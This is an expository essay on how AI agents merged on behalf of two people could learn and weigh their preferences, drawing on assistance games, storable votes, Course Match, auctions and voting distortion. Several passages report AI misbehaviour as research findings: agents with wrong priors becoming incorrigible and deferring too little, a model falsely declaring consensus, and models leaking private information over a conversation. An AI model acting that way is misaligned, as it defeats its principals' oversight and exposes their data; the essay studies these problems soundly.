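An agent that is still learning has reason to suspect that Ana left something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt. The robot then comes to a patch of lava. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive straight in, because the function doesn't penalise lava. The paper's robot treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants, written with grass and dirt in mind. Penalising lava would have led to the same behaviour on all the terrain she considered, so the robot can't infer from the omission whether she minds lava. Similarly, Ana gave her numbers while thinking about a site, a budget and an archive, so the fact that she didn't mention the path is only weak evidence that she doesn't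 care about it.

So suppose the joint agent thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana values the path at 20 and a 90% chance that she values it at 0. Her expected value is 2, which is more than Ben's 1, so with equal weights she keeps the path even though she never mentioned it. If the chance that she values it at 20 is 4% instead, her expected value is 0.8 and she loses the path.

Uncertainty alone therefore protects Ana only if the numbers happen to be in her favour. The robot in the lava example is safe because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also made it risk-averse, so it avoids whatever it can't evaluate. For Alice, this means a detour, but in a merger, caution on Ana's behalf makes Ben worse off, and he could fairly demand the same caution about everything he may have forgotten.

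If there is a 4% chance that Ana values the path at 20, an agent that can get a truthful answer before deciding expects 0.04 × 20 + 0.96 × 1 = 1.76, compared with 1 from giving Ben the path immediately. Asking therefore gains 0.76, and the agent should ask if the time and effort involved would lose less than that. The agent with a finished function lacks this advantage because it had no use for the answer. But the gain depends on Ana telling the truth. If she values the path at only 0.5, she can still say 20 and get it, unless large claims use up something she values, such as points from a limited budget.

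Present systems aren't very good at asking the right person. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models as assistants to several simulated users at once. One task was to schedule a meeting by collecting everyone's availability. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 85.2% of the time when users disclosed everything and 75.0% when they disclosed only part. Llama-3-70B often chose a time before asking for missing information, and in one case declared a consensus although a participant had stated a conflict.

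Yang and colleagues fixed the users' weights in advance, and availability is much easier to state than a value. They also found that many models leak more private information as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Such leaks would matter here because a joint agent will know how badly Ana wants things, and Ben could use that information in any dealings they still have outside the merger.

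### Values the agent never considers, or learns too late

At 4%, the question about the path was worth asking. If the probability is zero, the question is worth nothing and the agent will never ask it. Later evidence can't help, because no observation raises a probability from zero. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes the general point that an agent with an incorrect prior or an incorrect model of rewards won't converge on a person's true values. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.)

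In simulations, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that an agent whose model lacked some of the features a person cares about deferred to the person too little, and could do worse than an agent that simply followed orders. An agent whose model had irrelevant extra features deferred more than it needed to but still learned the right values in the end, so including too many features is much safer than including too few.

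An agent can also look for signs that its model is incomplete. In the same simulations, the agent followed its first ten orders, checked whether its model could explain them, and kept obeying if it couldn't. A joint agent might similarly notice that Ana keeps taking a longer route home for no reason it can identify. But obedience is a poor fallback for an agent with two principals, because Ana and Ben may give it opposite orders.

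*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* records a debate about how serious this problem is between Stuart Russell, who founded a centre at Berkeley that works on assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argued that an agent can become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior rules out the true one. Even then, he said, people would do well if pursuing the goal it settled on gave them 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when more evidence no longer seems worth gathering, and that under any learning rule anyone now knows how to state, its best guess by then would be far from what people value.

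Russell's point about the 99.9% is true but assumes a good outcome. The results on fragile objectives in the previous section show that an almost correct goal can still lead to a terrible outcome. In a merger, the principals also disagree about when the agent should stop learning. Anything it learns about Ana can move resources from Ben to her, so Ben would prefer that it stop asking her questions early.

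An agent that considers the right hypothesis can still learn the truth too late. Suppose Ana is travelling and can't answer for a month, and Ben wants to dig up the path now. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy in such a case balances expected reward against the ability to serve whatever the true goal turns out to be. The balance depends on how likely the agent is to learn that goal at each step. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) recommends that an agent go ahead with plans that change a lot, but pause to learn more when a step would destroy valuable options. With the 4% probability, Ben should wait if the loss from waiting is less than 0.76. While they wait, a rival who doesn't pause may gain an advantage over both Ana and Ben.

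Ana's values may also change while the agent studies them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms that can follow one person's changing preferences, as long as the whole sequence of changes is fixed before the game begins. It also proves fundamental limits on learning when the changes can depend on what happens during the game. Ana's preferences could change in this second way, since a month of questions about the path could make her love it.

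### Two uncertain people on one scale

To add up what it learns, the agent has to put Ana's and Ben's utilities on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change who gets what. Any scale works for one person, and *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two interchangeably, one where the person's numbers add up to 1 and one where the squares of those numbers do. Ana's and Ben's original numbers each add up to 100, and the budget is worth 30 to each of them. If each person's numbers are rescaled so that their squares add up to 1, the budget is worth 0.44 to Ana and 0.49 to Ben, so the agent gives all of it to Ben. On the original scales, Ana then ends up with 60 and Ben with 80, instead of 70 each.

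Learning then changes the scale. Suppose each person's total must stay at 100 and the agent discovers that the path is worth 20 to Ana. Her numbers now add up to 120, so rescaling lowers the budget's value to her from 30 to 25, while its value to Ben barely changes. Ana gets the path and loses her third of the budget. If the agent doesn't rescale, she keeps both, but then people gain influence by discovering new things they care about, and they will probably discover many.

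When the agent is uncertain about Ana's preferences, the result depends on whether it rescales her numbers under each hypothesis and then averages them, or averages first and then rescales. With a 5.5% probability that she loves the path, its rescaled value to her is 0.92 if the agent rescales first and 1.09 if it averages first. Ben's rescaled value is 0.99, so Ben gets the path under the first method and Ana gets it under the second.

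Ana and Ben might believe there is a fact about how strongly each of them feels, and ask the agent to estimate it. Suppose it concludes that one of Ana's points is equally likely to stand for twice or half as much as one of Ben's. On average, one of Ana's points is then worth 1.25 of Ben's (the mean of 2 and 0.5), and one of Ben's is also worth 1.25 of Ana's. Whichever person's scale the contract uses, the other person gets extra weight, so each will argue for the other's scale.

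All these calculations assume that a single number can represent how much someone values a thing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents must allow for incomplete preferences. The agent would then need several utility functions for each person, and the parties would have more scales to agree on.

### People who wish others harm

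A sum of utilities counts every preference the procedures find, including a wish for someone else to be worse off. Suppose Ben has no use for the path but dislikes Ana so much that closing it would be worth 25 to him. That is more than her 20, so the agent closes it. Harm also often takes little effort, since burning an archive is much less work than assembling one, so someone who enjoys causing harm can get a lot of satisfaction from few resources.

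Normalising can make matters worse. A common method sets each person's worst possible outcome at 0 and their best at 100, which caps how much anyone's suffering can count. If two people want above all to see Ana suffer, their combined 200 outweighs her 100, no matter what the agent would have to do to her.

The method can hurt Ana even if nobody is malicious. Suppose the worst thing a powerful agent could do to her is 880 points below having nothing. Her best outcome, which includes the path, is 120 points above having nothing, so her scale now covers 1,000 points. When the method shrinks that range to 100 points, the site is worth 6 to her and the budget 3. If Ben has nothing comparable to fear, he gets the site, the budget and the archive, only because the agent could hurt Ana badly.

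Ana would refuse a merger like that if she foresaw it. But she signs the contract before the agent has learned what Ben values, so she can judge it only by what she expects the agent to learn. The contract could exclude hostile preferences, but these are hard to define, because even a builder who simply wants to win a job also wants the other bidders to lose it.

A limit on harm is simpler. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive rules that maximise total welfare subject to a limit on how badly any individual may do. Ana could insist on never falling below 50, which is what the court's division would give her. That rules out the worst cases, but the agent measures her welfare with the utilities it has learned so far, so the limit doesn't protect a path she loves if the agent hasn't learned that she loves it.

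## Giving each principal a budget of points

In the other half of the reply to Dai, Shah suggested giving each person points in proportion to their current resources, which they would spend to influence specific choices. Ana would then use up points by exaggerating how much she loves her footpath. Shah offered this as a starting point that somebody could presumably improve.

Points require much less knowledge than a merger. When a decision comes up, Ana's AI only has to judge how much that decision matters to her compared with other things she could spend the points on, not how much a whole future is worth to her. It can ask her if it isn't sure. The sizes of the budgets serve as the weights, so nobody has to compare her feelings with Ben's. This doesn't make the weights fair, because if Ana starts out twice as rich as Ben, she gets twice the influence.

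Suppose the question of the path comes up a year after Ana and Ben made their deal. Ben cares so little about it that he won't spend more than one point, so Ana gets the path if she has two points left, even though she never mentioned it before. She can't pretend to care strongly about every path in town, because she would soon run out of points.

But points help only when someone recognises that there is a choice to make. A contractor working on the site might tear up the path before anyone thinks of asking Ana. Even if someone does ask her, she might have already spent all her points. She could keep some in reserve, but how many she needs depends on the stakes of decisions that nobody has foreseen. It also matters who sets the agenda. If Ben can propose closing the path every month, Ana has to spend points every month to defend it, and he wins as soon as she has too few left.

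### Saving votes for later

Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, analysed a simple points system. A committee decides one yes-or-no question at each meeting. Every member gets one vote per meeting and can save it for later. Casella's example was the council of the European Central Bank, which meets every month to decide whether to change interest rates. Its members may care more about some decisions than others.

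In the simplest case, there are two voters and two meetings. Each voter's feeling about a question is a random number between −1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly in favour), and voters know today's number but not tomorrow's. A voter who saves today's vote will have two tomorrow. The best strategy is to vote today if today's question matters at least as much as an average question tomorrow, after any discount for delay. So all a voter needs to know about the future is how much they care about a typical decision.

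If all numbers between −1 and 1 are equally likely and nobody discounts the future, Casella's formulas give each voter an expected 0.281 over the two meetings, compared with 0.25 if votes can't be saved. Always siding with the person who cares more would give 0.333, and tossing a coin every time would give 0. Saving votes therefore closes three-eighths of the gap between 0.25 and 0.333. Casella proved that two voters always gain from storable votes, however many meetings there are, and that the relative gain grows with the number of meetings.

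In the same setting, storable votes did no better than ordinary votes when there were three or five voters and only two meetings. Everyone spends all their remaining votes at the last meeting, so a voter who saved one may defeat a majority without caring more about the decision than they do. Casella found that storable votes do better with more meetings and less polarised feelings. They also require that voters cannot renegotiate as the last meeting approaches, which Casella assumed.

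Storable votes seem to work well even when people don't play the optimal strategy, which is hard to calculate for larger committees. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that subjects didn't play it but did cast more votes when they cared more, and the outcomes were nearly as efficient as the theory predicts.

Storable votes also partly answer Dai's complaint about lawmakers' pet projects. Vote trading reduces the influence of lawmakers left out of the trade, whereas a lawmaker who spends saved votes on a bridge for their district leaves the others with more influence over later decisions. But if the bridge costs every other district a little, each of their lawmakers may decide that stopping it isn't worth the votes.

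### Linking many decisions

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved that the remaining loss can become negligible if there are enough similar decisions. In one of their examples, two people face a yes-or-no choice, and each person's preference is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Suppose they vote and toss a coin if they disagree. In a quarter of cases, they disagree and one of them cares twice as much as the other, and the coin then favours the person who cares less half the time. Asking how much they care is useless, because both would say 2. But if there are two decisions, each person can say which one they care about more, and has a reason to answer truthfully.

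When there are many decisions, each person must report −2 for a quarter of them, −1 for another quarter, and so on. These reports are taken as true, and each decision goes to the person who reports the stronger preference. Ana can report only a limited number of 2s, so she does best to use them where she feels that strongly. If she happens to have a few more strong preferences than her quota allows, she has to understate some.

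The general theorem starts from a target rule, which assigns a decision to every combination of preferences. The rule must be Pareto efficient, judged by the payoffs people expect before they learn their own preferences. Jackson and Sonnenschein showed that with quotas like these, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as the quotas permit. As the number of decisions *K* grows, every equilibrium gives people close to what they would get if the target rule were applied to their true preferences. Someone who reports as truthfully as possible gets close to this even if others report less truthfully, and groups that conspire gain almost nothing.

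The shortfall is on the order of 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many decisions. For two-party bargaining, *A note on linked bargaining* gives a refined version in which the shortfall shrinks exponentially. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness, but the theorem still holds.

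The theorem assumes that the decisions are copies of one problem and that preferences are statistically independent across people and across decisions. A person's total utility must be the sum of their utilities from each decision, and can't depend on what other people know. Whoever sets the quotas must also know how often each person has each preference.

That last assumption is hard to meet for principals who can't state their values. Somebody has to know how often Ana will care strongly, even if nobody has to list what she cares about. If she feels strongly about twice as many things as her quota allows, she will have to understate half of them. Independence can fail too, since a flood in the archive would make many decisions urgent at once. And the decision to pulp her family's letters happens only once, so winning a hundred minor decisions about shelving wouldn't make up for losing that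 one.

Two extensions make the result more useful for Ana and Ben. The decisions can be spread over time, with each person using up their quotas as they go, provided everyone is patient enough. People can also be allowed to walk away after seeing all the outcomes, as Ana and Ben could by going to court, provided the target rule makes everyone better off on average than having no deal. But anyone who walks away cancels the whole package, including the decisions that went well.

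### A bidder who knows too much

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 points to bid on the site, the budget and the archive, and the higher bid wins each item. If both bid what the items are worth to them, Ana wins the site, Ben wins the archive, and they tie for the budget. Splitting the budget equally gives Ana 75 points of value and Ben 65.

Now suppose Ana knows that Ben will bid honestly.

| | Ben's bid | Ana's bid | Winner | Worth to the winner |
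|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 20 | 21 | Ana | 60 |
| Budget | 30 | 31 | Ana | 30 |
| Archive | 50 | 48 | Ben | 50 |

Ana gets 90 and Ben gets 50. The total is still 140, the most any division can achieve, but Ben gets no more than a court would have given him. All the gains from cooperating go to Ana because she knew more about him than he knew about her.

If Ben predicts these bids, he can bid 32 for the budget and 49 for the archive and get 80. Ana would then want to change her bids too. Whatever they bid, at least one of them would want to change after seeing the other's bids. Guessing can also waste value. If Ana bids only 21 for the site and Ben happens to bid 22, the site goes to Ben, who values it at 20, instead of Ana, who values it at 60.

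Quotas wouldn't help Ben here. Suppose Ana must bid 60, 30 and 10 but can choose which bid goes on which item. She bids 60 for the budget and 30 for the site, wins both and gets 90 again. In the theorem, Ana can't do this because she can't predict which decisions Ben will care about most. AIs that study each other's principals may often be able to predict this.

### Course Match

Having many participants offers another kind of protection, because each person's report then has little effect on prices. Course Match, the system that the Wharton business school uses to assign MBA courses, relies on this. In autumn 2017, it had to allocate 300 sections of 90 courses among 1,700 students, according to Wharton's *Course Match* (2017). *Course Match*, by Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), describes the system, which implements a mechanism that the economist Eric Budish proposed in 2011.

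Students have a budget of tokens, but they rate courses instead of bidding on them. They give each course a rating from 0 to 100, and can add or subtract up to 200 for any pair of courses that go especially well or badly together. The value of a schedule is the sum of its ratings and adjustments. The software then looks for prices at which nearly every course has the right number of students when everyone gets the best schedule they can afford. Wharton's *Course Match manual* (2020) warns that a student's favourite course may be cheap, since prices depend on the demand from all students.

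This removes the reason for Ana's trick, because a student pays the same price for a course whether they rated it 60 or 100 and gains nothing by learning that a rival rated it 59. Leftover tokens are worthless, so nobody needs to lower their ratings to save tokens. Wharton's previous system, an auction in which students bid points, implicitly treated leftover points as valuable, which gave students bad incentives and led to inefficient and unfair results.

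No system can do this perfectly, because for problems like course allocation, the only rules that are always efficient and never reward lying are dictatorships. Budish's mechanism makes small compromises. Budgets are slightly unequal, and a student may envy someone else's schedule, but removing one course from that schedule would end the envy. If the prices leave some courses overfull, the software repeatedly raises the price of whichever course is most overfull until none are. It then gives everyone a slightly larger budget and lets students take turns buying the remaining seats.

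Honesty is close to optimal when there are very many students. But *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that this doesn't guarantee honesty with realistic numbers of students. Profitable manipulations were hard to find, and the flaw seems fixable. Two people like Ana and Ben can't rely on large numbers, because every report either of them makes can move the prices.

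Budgets can be based on things other than wealth, which Shah's proposal would use. Columbia Business School has given second-year students larger budgets than first-years. Wharton's *Fall 2026 Course Match Newsletter* (2026) offers students 500 extra tokens for completing a survey, which brings their budget to 5,500 a term.

### How well students report what they want

Before Wharton adopted Course Match, Budish and Judd Kessler tested it against the old auction in a laboratory. Each student wanted a schedule of up to five courses out of 25. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) reports that 42.4% of students preferred their Course Match schedule, 31.8% preferred their auction schedule, and the rest were indifferent. Students also considered Course Match fairer.

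But the students' reports were incomplete. On average, they rated only half of the courses and adjusted about one of the 300 possible pairs, and the median student adjusted none. Budish and Kessler also asked students to compare the schedule they had received with several others. About 84% of the answers agreed with the students' ratings. When an answer disagreed with the ratings, the median difference in rated value between the two schedules was 13%. Budish and Kessler concluded that students reported their preferences accurately enough to benefit from the system.

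Soumalias and colleagues estimated the harm from these mistakes by simulating 100 students and 25 courses, with 25% more seats than the students wanted in total. They chose the simulated students' mistakes to match the laboratory results. They also tested a version of Course Match that asks each student extra questions of the form "Do you prefer this schedule or that one?"

| How courses are assigned | Average student | Worst-off student |
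|---|---|---|
| Course Match with full knowledge of preferences | 100 | 73.1 |
| Course Match without reporting mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Students choose in random order, with mistakes | 76.5 | 30.3 |
| Course Match with mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| The same, plus 10 comparisons per student | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| The same, plus 20 comparisons per student | 90.2 | 55.1 |

The prices and budgets mainly help the worst-off student. They raise the average student's result by less than three points over choosing in random order, whereas mistakes lower it by almost twenty. Ten comparisons recover more than eight of those points, so even a good way of dividing things works much better with a little more knowledge of what people want.

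To choose the questions, the system trains a small neural network on each student's ratings and uses it to find promising schedules within the student's budget to ask about. A simplified example in the paper shows how this corrects mistakes. A student values four courses at 85, 70, 50 and 40 but reports 75, 77, 42 and 45. Her budget covers any two of them except the first and second together. Based on her report, she would get the second and fourth courses, which are really worth 110 to her. The system asks whether she would prefer the first and fourth, and she says yes, so it raises its estimate for the first course and lowers its estimate for the second. After another question, it gives her the first and third courses, which are worth 135 to her, more than any other pair within her budget.

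She only ranked options in her two answers and never had to correct a number. But the questions have to be well chosen. Ten comparisons between random schedules raised the average only from 79.3 to 79.9.

These results come from simulated students who always answered the comparisons correctly, although the gains remained high in another test where many answers were wrong. The simulation also assumed that students forget to rate the courses they value least, but Ana forgot a path worth twice the value she had stated for the archive. And every course is listed from the start, so a student who skips one could have noticed it, while the path wasn't on any list.

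### Letting a language model answer

Ana may not want to answer twenty questions every time something has to be divided. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer the comparison questions for the student, based on a short description of what the student wants. A student might write that she likes her courses close together so she can have a day off, or that two courses cover the same material and she wants only one. Few students had expressed such preferences through the pair adjustments.

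In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% compared with using their ratings alone. Students who answered 20 comparisons themselves gained 14.2%. The models often answered wrongly, but every model tested was right more than 71% of the time, and the training method tolerates errors as long as more than half the answers are right.

This is close to Shah's idea of an AI that uses a person's budget without a full account of their values. But the test was easy in two ways. Every student could have any five courses, so nobody competed for seats. And the descriptions were written by another language model that was given the student's true values. A real student who forgets a course when filling in the ratings may well leave it out of the description too.

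Students get a chance to fix such mistakes. According to Wharton's *Course Match* page, schedules for autumn 2026 come out on 18 August, and students can request changes until noon on 20 August, four days before classes begin. After that, they can still add courses with free seats, first come, first served. Ana could get similar protection if the deal prevented Ben from pulping anything in the archive for a few months. Ben would have to pay to store the papers, and she might have to give him some points in return.

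## Auctions and votes that ask a limited number of questions

Asking each student for ten comparisons improved Course Match, even though none of the answers contained a number. Two AIs that want to cooperate sometimes need even less information. Ana and Ben rank the three items in opposite orders, so if a court has given each of them half of every item, the rankings alone show that Ana should swap her half of the archive for Ben's half of the site. She then has 75 and he has 65. No further trade can help both of them, and this holds for any values that fit the two rankings.

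Now suppose Ben's values are 50 for the site, 40 for the budget and 10 for the archive. He and Ana then rank the items in the same order, so their rankings no longer show a trade, but one exists because Ben cares more than Ana about the budget relative to the site. Their AIs can find it by asking each of them whether they prefer all of the budget or 55% of the site. Ana prefers the share of the site (33 against 30) and Ben prefers the budget (40 against 27.5). If each starts with half of every item, Ben can therefore give Ana 27.5% of the site for her half of the budget. Ana gains 1.5 (16.5 − 15) and Ben gains 6.25 (20 − 13.75).

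Any percentage between 50 and 80 would have revealed this trade. At 40%, both would have chosen the budget, and at 90%, both would have chosen the site. The percentage also affects how the gains are divided, so whoever writes the question can favour one side even if both people answer honestly. At 75%, Ana would trade her half of the budget for 37.5% of the site, gaining 7.5 while Ben gained only 1.25.

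One question doesn't reveal every good trade. After the trade at 55%, Ana could give Ben her half of the archive for another tenth of the site, which would gain her one more point and leave him no worse off. The AIs would need to ask another question to discover this, and answering it may not be worth Ana's time.

### Prices as proof

An auctioneer can ask questions of this kind by announcing prices. Suppose Ana and Ben can also pay each other, and their original values are sums of money. The auctioneer announces a price of 40 for the site and 30 each for the budget and the archive. At these prices, Ana wants the site and not the archive, Ben wants the archive and not the site, and neither minds who buys the budget. So giving Ana the site and Ben the archive produces the highest possible total. The auctioneer has learned that the site is worth at least 40 to Ana and at most 40 to Ben, but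 not that its exact value is 60 to Ana and 20 to Ben.

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that always finds a division with the highest total value must also reveal prices that support it, even if nobody mentions a price. Prices support a division if, at those prices, nobody would rather have a different bundle and no other division would bring in more money. The prices may differ from person to person, and the price of a bundle needn't be the sum of the prices of its items.

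The proof constructs the prices from the answers people have given. Ana's price for switching to any other division is the most she could gain from the switch, given her answers so far. Ben's prices are defined the same way. Ana can't want to switch at her prices, because her true gain is never larger than the price. The two prices for a switch also can't add up to more than zero. If they did, the switch could still raise the total, given the answers so far, and the procedure would have needed more questions before it could stop.

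This holds even if everyone is honest, and also for mergers. A merged agent that maximises the sum of Ana's and Ben's values needs information that implies supporting prices, just as an auctioneer does, so merging doesn't reduce what somebody has to find out about the principals. Its advantage in Dai's scenario is that the merging AIs already know their own values and can exchange them much faster than Ana can answer questions.

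Ana and Ben can get a similar result without money. In *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, Segal (2007) showed that for a large class of rules for collective choice, the way to verify an outcome that reveals the least information is to give each person a set of options from which they would pick that outcome. The question about 55% of the site works like this, since it offers both of them the same rate of exchange and lets each choose a side.

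### When items interact

One price per item is enough if a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, or if the items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never makes people want less of another. But the site may be useless to Ana without the budget to build on it. When items can interact in any way, a procedure may need a separate price for every bundle, which means 7 prices for three items and more than a billion for thirty.

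The hardest case is when Ben's value for each bundle is exactly what Ana would lose by giving it up. Every division then has the same total value. To confirm that no division is better than the others, the procedure has to determine Ana's exact value for every bundle, since a slightly different value for any of them would break the tie.

Accepting a less efficient result does little to reduce the communication needed. Selling everything as one lot to the higher of two bidders guarantees at least half of the best possible total value. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any more than half with 40 items can require the bidders to send 138 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. They calculated that a typist would need 164 years to enter that much. Two AIs could exchange it in minutes, although 60 items would require nearly a million times more. The main difficulty is that the AIs have to get the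 information from Ana and Ben, who are no faster than the typist.

These are worst cases, and Nisan and Segal wanted auction designers to respond by specifying which kinds of preferences a design suits. Suppose, for instance, that the value an item adds for a bidder never rises as that bidder gets more items. An auctioneer can then hand out the items one by one, each to whoever reports the largest added value. With ten bidders and 40 items, the bidders report 400 numbers, and the result is guaranteed to reach at least half of the highest possible total value. Selling everything as one lot guarantees only a tenth. Even with such preferences, guaranteeing the exact optimum still takes an exponential amount of communication.

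Nisan and Segal also showed how to make honesty profitable by paying each bidder the value that all the others report receiving. Each bidder then gains exactly when the total rises. But if Ana and Ben each end up with the full 140, counting their own value and the payment, they receive 280 between them, and the extra 140 has to be recovered through fees that don't depend on the payer's own answers. Fees of 70 each would balance only if the total is 140. If it were 150, someone else would have to put in 10.

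### Language models that answer for bidders

Auction researchers distinguish two main kinds of question. A value query is a question about what a bundle is worth to someone. A demand query presents a bundle and a set of prices, and the person says whether they are happy with that bundle or would prefer another. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could reduce the number of such questions.

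In this auction, every bidder has a proxy that keeps a list of bundles and their values. The auctioneer computes the best allocation and prices for these lists, then asks each proxy whether its bidder is satisfied. If a bidder isn't, the proxy gets new information from the bidder and revises the list. The auctioneer repeats the process until every bidder is satisfied.

A conventional proxy starts with a demand query. If the bidder prefers a different bundle, the proxy asks what that bundle is worth. It then asks what the bundle would be worth without each item in turn, and drops the items that make no difference. Huang and colleagues compared this proxy with three that used a language model by counting the interactions with each bidder needed to reach 75% of the best possible total value.

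| Proxy | Interactions per bidder |
|---|---|
| Conventional | 10 |
| Language model chooses the value and demand queries | About 10 |
| The same, and guesses the value of every other bundle | 4 |
| The same, and first asks one open question | 2 |

Letting the model choose the questions made almost no difference. The improvement came from its guesses about the value of bundles nobody had asked about, which it lowered by a quarter to avoid overbidding. A fourth design used the language model for ten rounds, then switched to the conventional method and phased out the guesses. It kept the fast start and eventually reached the optimum, but needed about ten more interactions than the conventional proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly.

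The open question may matter most for people like Ana. Value and demand queries cover only the items for sale. A demand query about giving up the archive might remind Ana of her family's letters, but no such query would remind her of the footpath. She might mention her walks, though, if her proxy asks what she hopes to do with the site.

The experiment was small and fairly easy. Each of the three auctions had six items, such as jams or electric scooters, and three bidders took part at a time. The same model, GPT-4o mini, invented the bidders, answered for them and served as their proxies. A model from Google gave the bidders' bundles broadly similar values, so the bidders weren't peculiar to one company's model. But two models can produce similar shoppers who are unlike real people. Huang and colleagues also assumed that bidders are honest with their proxies. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024,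 and current models would probably guess better.

A proxy's guesses can also reflect the model's preferences instead of the person's. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices in economic tradeoffs change with how the options are presented. If Ana's proxy preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, Ben's AI could offer it a series of trades that each looked good but together left Ana poorer.

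Ana is safer if her proxy uses its guesses only to decide what to ask. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) cites earlier auctions in which a statistical model helps select the questions, while the final allocation can be based on what bidders reported. Such a proxy might guess that Ana doesn't care about the archive, but it would have to ask her before selling it. This proxy would need more of her time than one that bids on its guesses.

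### Choosing one option for everyone

Ana and Ben can split a building site, but a town that needs a new road has to choose one route for everybody. Suppose Ana values route A at 100 and route B at 0, while Ben values A at 49 and B at 51. They rank different routes first, so their votes tie. If the voting rule breaks the tie in favour of B, the total value is 51, whereas A would have given 149, almost three times as much. The distortion of a rule is the largest ratio, over all the utilities people might have, of the best possible total to the total the rule achieves.

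Totals like these require a common scale, so researchers usually assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. Under that assumption, an ordinary plurality vote over *m* options has a distortion of at most *m*². The winner is the favourite of at least 1/*m* of the voters, and each of them values it at 1/*m* or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/*m*², while no option can average more than 1.

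*Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) notes that no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the rule can use randomness, the best possible distortion grows only like √*m*. For 100 options, these rates are 10,000 and 10. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) describes these worst-case bounds as well understood and studies harder questions, such as how to compute a given rule's exact distortion.

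Two people can do much better than these figures. If Ana and Ben toss a coin and the winner picks the route, their expected total is at least half the sum of what each would get from their own favourite. No route can be worth more to them in total than that sum, so the coin toss gives them at least half the best possible total on average, however many routes there are and whatever scales they use. This guarantee holds only if no route is worth less than zero to either of them, so it could fail if, for example, Ben's favourite route runs through Ana's house.

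As in auctions, rankings are more informative when preferences have a suitable structure. If voters and options are points in a space, and voters prefer options closer to them, the best rule without randomness has a distortion of 3 for any number of options. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) shows that voters don't need to give full rankings, because about *m* comparisons each, in two rounds, are enough to keep the distortion below a constant. But this structure is a strong assumption. If Ana loves both the site and the archive and Ben loves the site, it implies that Ben likes the archive too.

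### A few questions about strength

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) examines how much a voting rule that already has everyone's ranking gains from asking each person a few questions about how much they value particular options.

| Questions per person, besides the ranking | Distortion grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| None | *m*² |
| 1 | *m* |
| About log *m* | √*m* |
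| About (log *m*)² | Constant |

If each person answers only one question, they state what their favourite is worth to them, and the rule picks the option with the highest total of stated values. Rules that achieve better results use each person's ranking to search quickly. To find the last option on Ana's list that is worth at least a tenth as much as her favourite, she states the value of the middle option, then of the middle option in the half that must contain the answer, and so on. About ten questions are enough for a list of 1,000 options. The rule then counts every option from second place down to the one found as worth only as much as that one. Repeating the search with other fractions gives more accurate estimates of her values.

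The results with questions don't require everyone's utilities to add up to the same number, and they still hold if answers are wrong by a constant factor. When utilities add up to 1, people can answer yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether one option is worth at least three times as much to them as another. But the proven number of questions is some multiple of (log *m*)², which is about 44 for 100 options, so these methods need fewer questions than asking about every option only when the list is longer than that.

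Ebadian and Shah (2025) prove in *Every Bit Helps* that with a small fixed number of questions per person, λ, the best possible distortion grows like the λ-th root of the number of options or the number of people, whichever is smaller. For example, it grows like the square root with two questions and the cube root with three. A small group can therefore vote on a very long list of options, because the distortion then depends on the number of people rather than the length of the list.

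The method directs later questions to where they matter most. Suppose 100 doctors each need an office and the manager can ask each of them two questions. The manager first asks each doctor what their favourite office is worth to them. The algorithm then treats each office as if there were ten copies of it and lets the doctors pick from what is left, starting with those who gave the highest values. The manager's second question to each doctor is about the office they picked. The algorithm uses the answers to find the best assignment of the real offices.

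The first question is often the most valuable. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) studies two groups who rank each other and must be paired so that no two people would leave their partners for each other. Asking each person one question guarantees at least half of the best total utility, but getting close to all of it takes many more questions. All these results assume honest answers.

### Training one AI on everybody's comparisons

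Developers run a kind of vote when they train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much average utility this loses. In their model, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and the chance of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference in value and on a number β, which measures how reliably choices follow values. If β is 5, users choose the answer they value more 99% of the time when the values differ by 1, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

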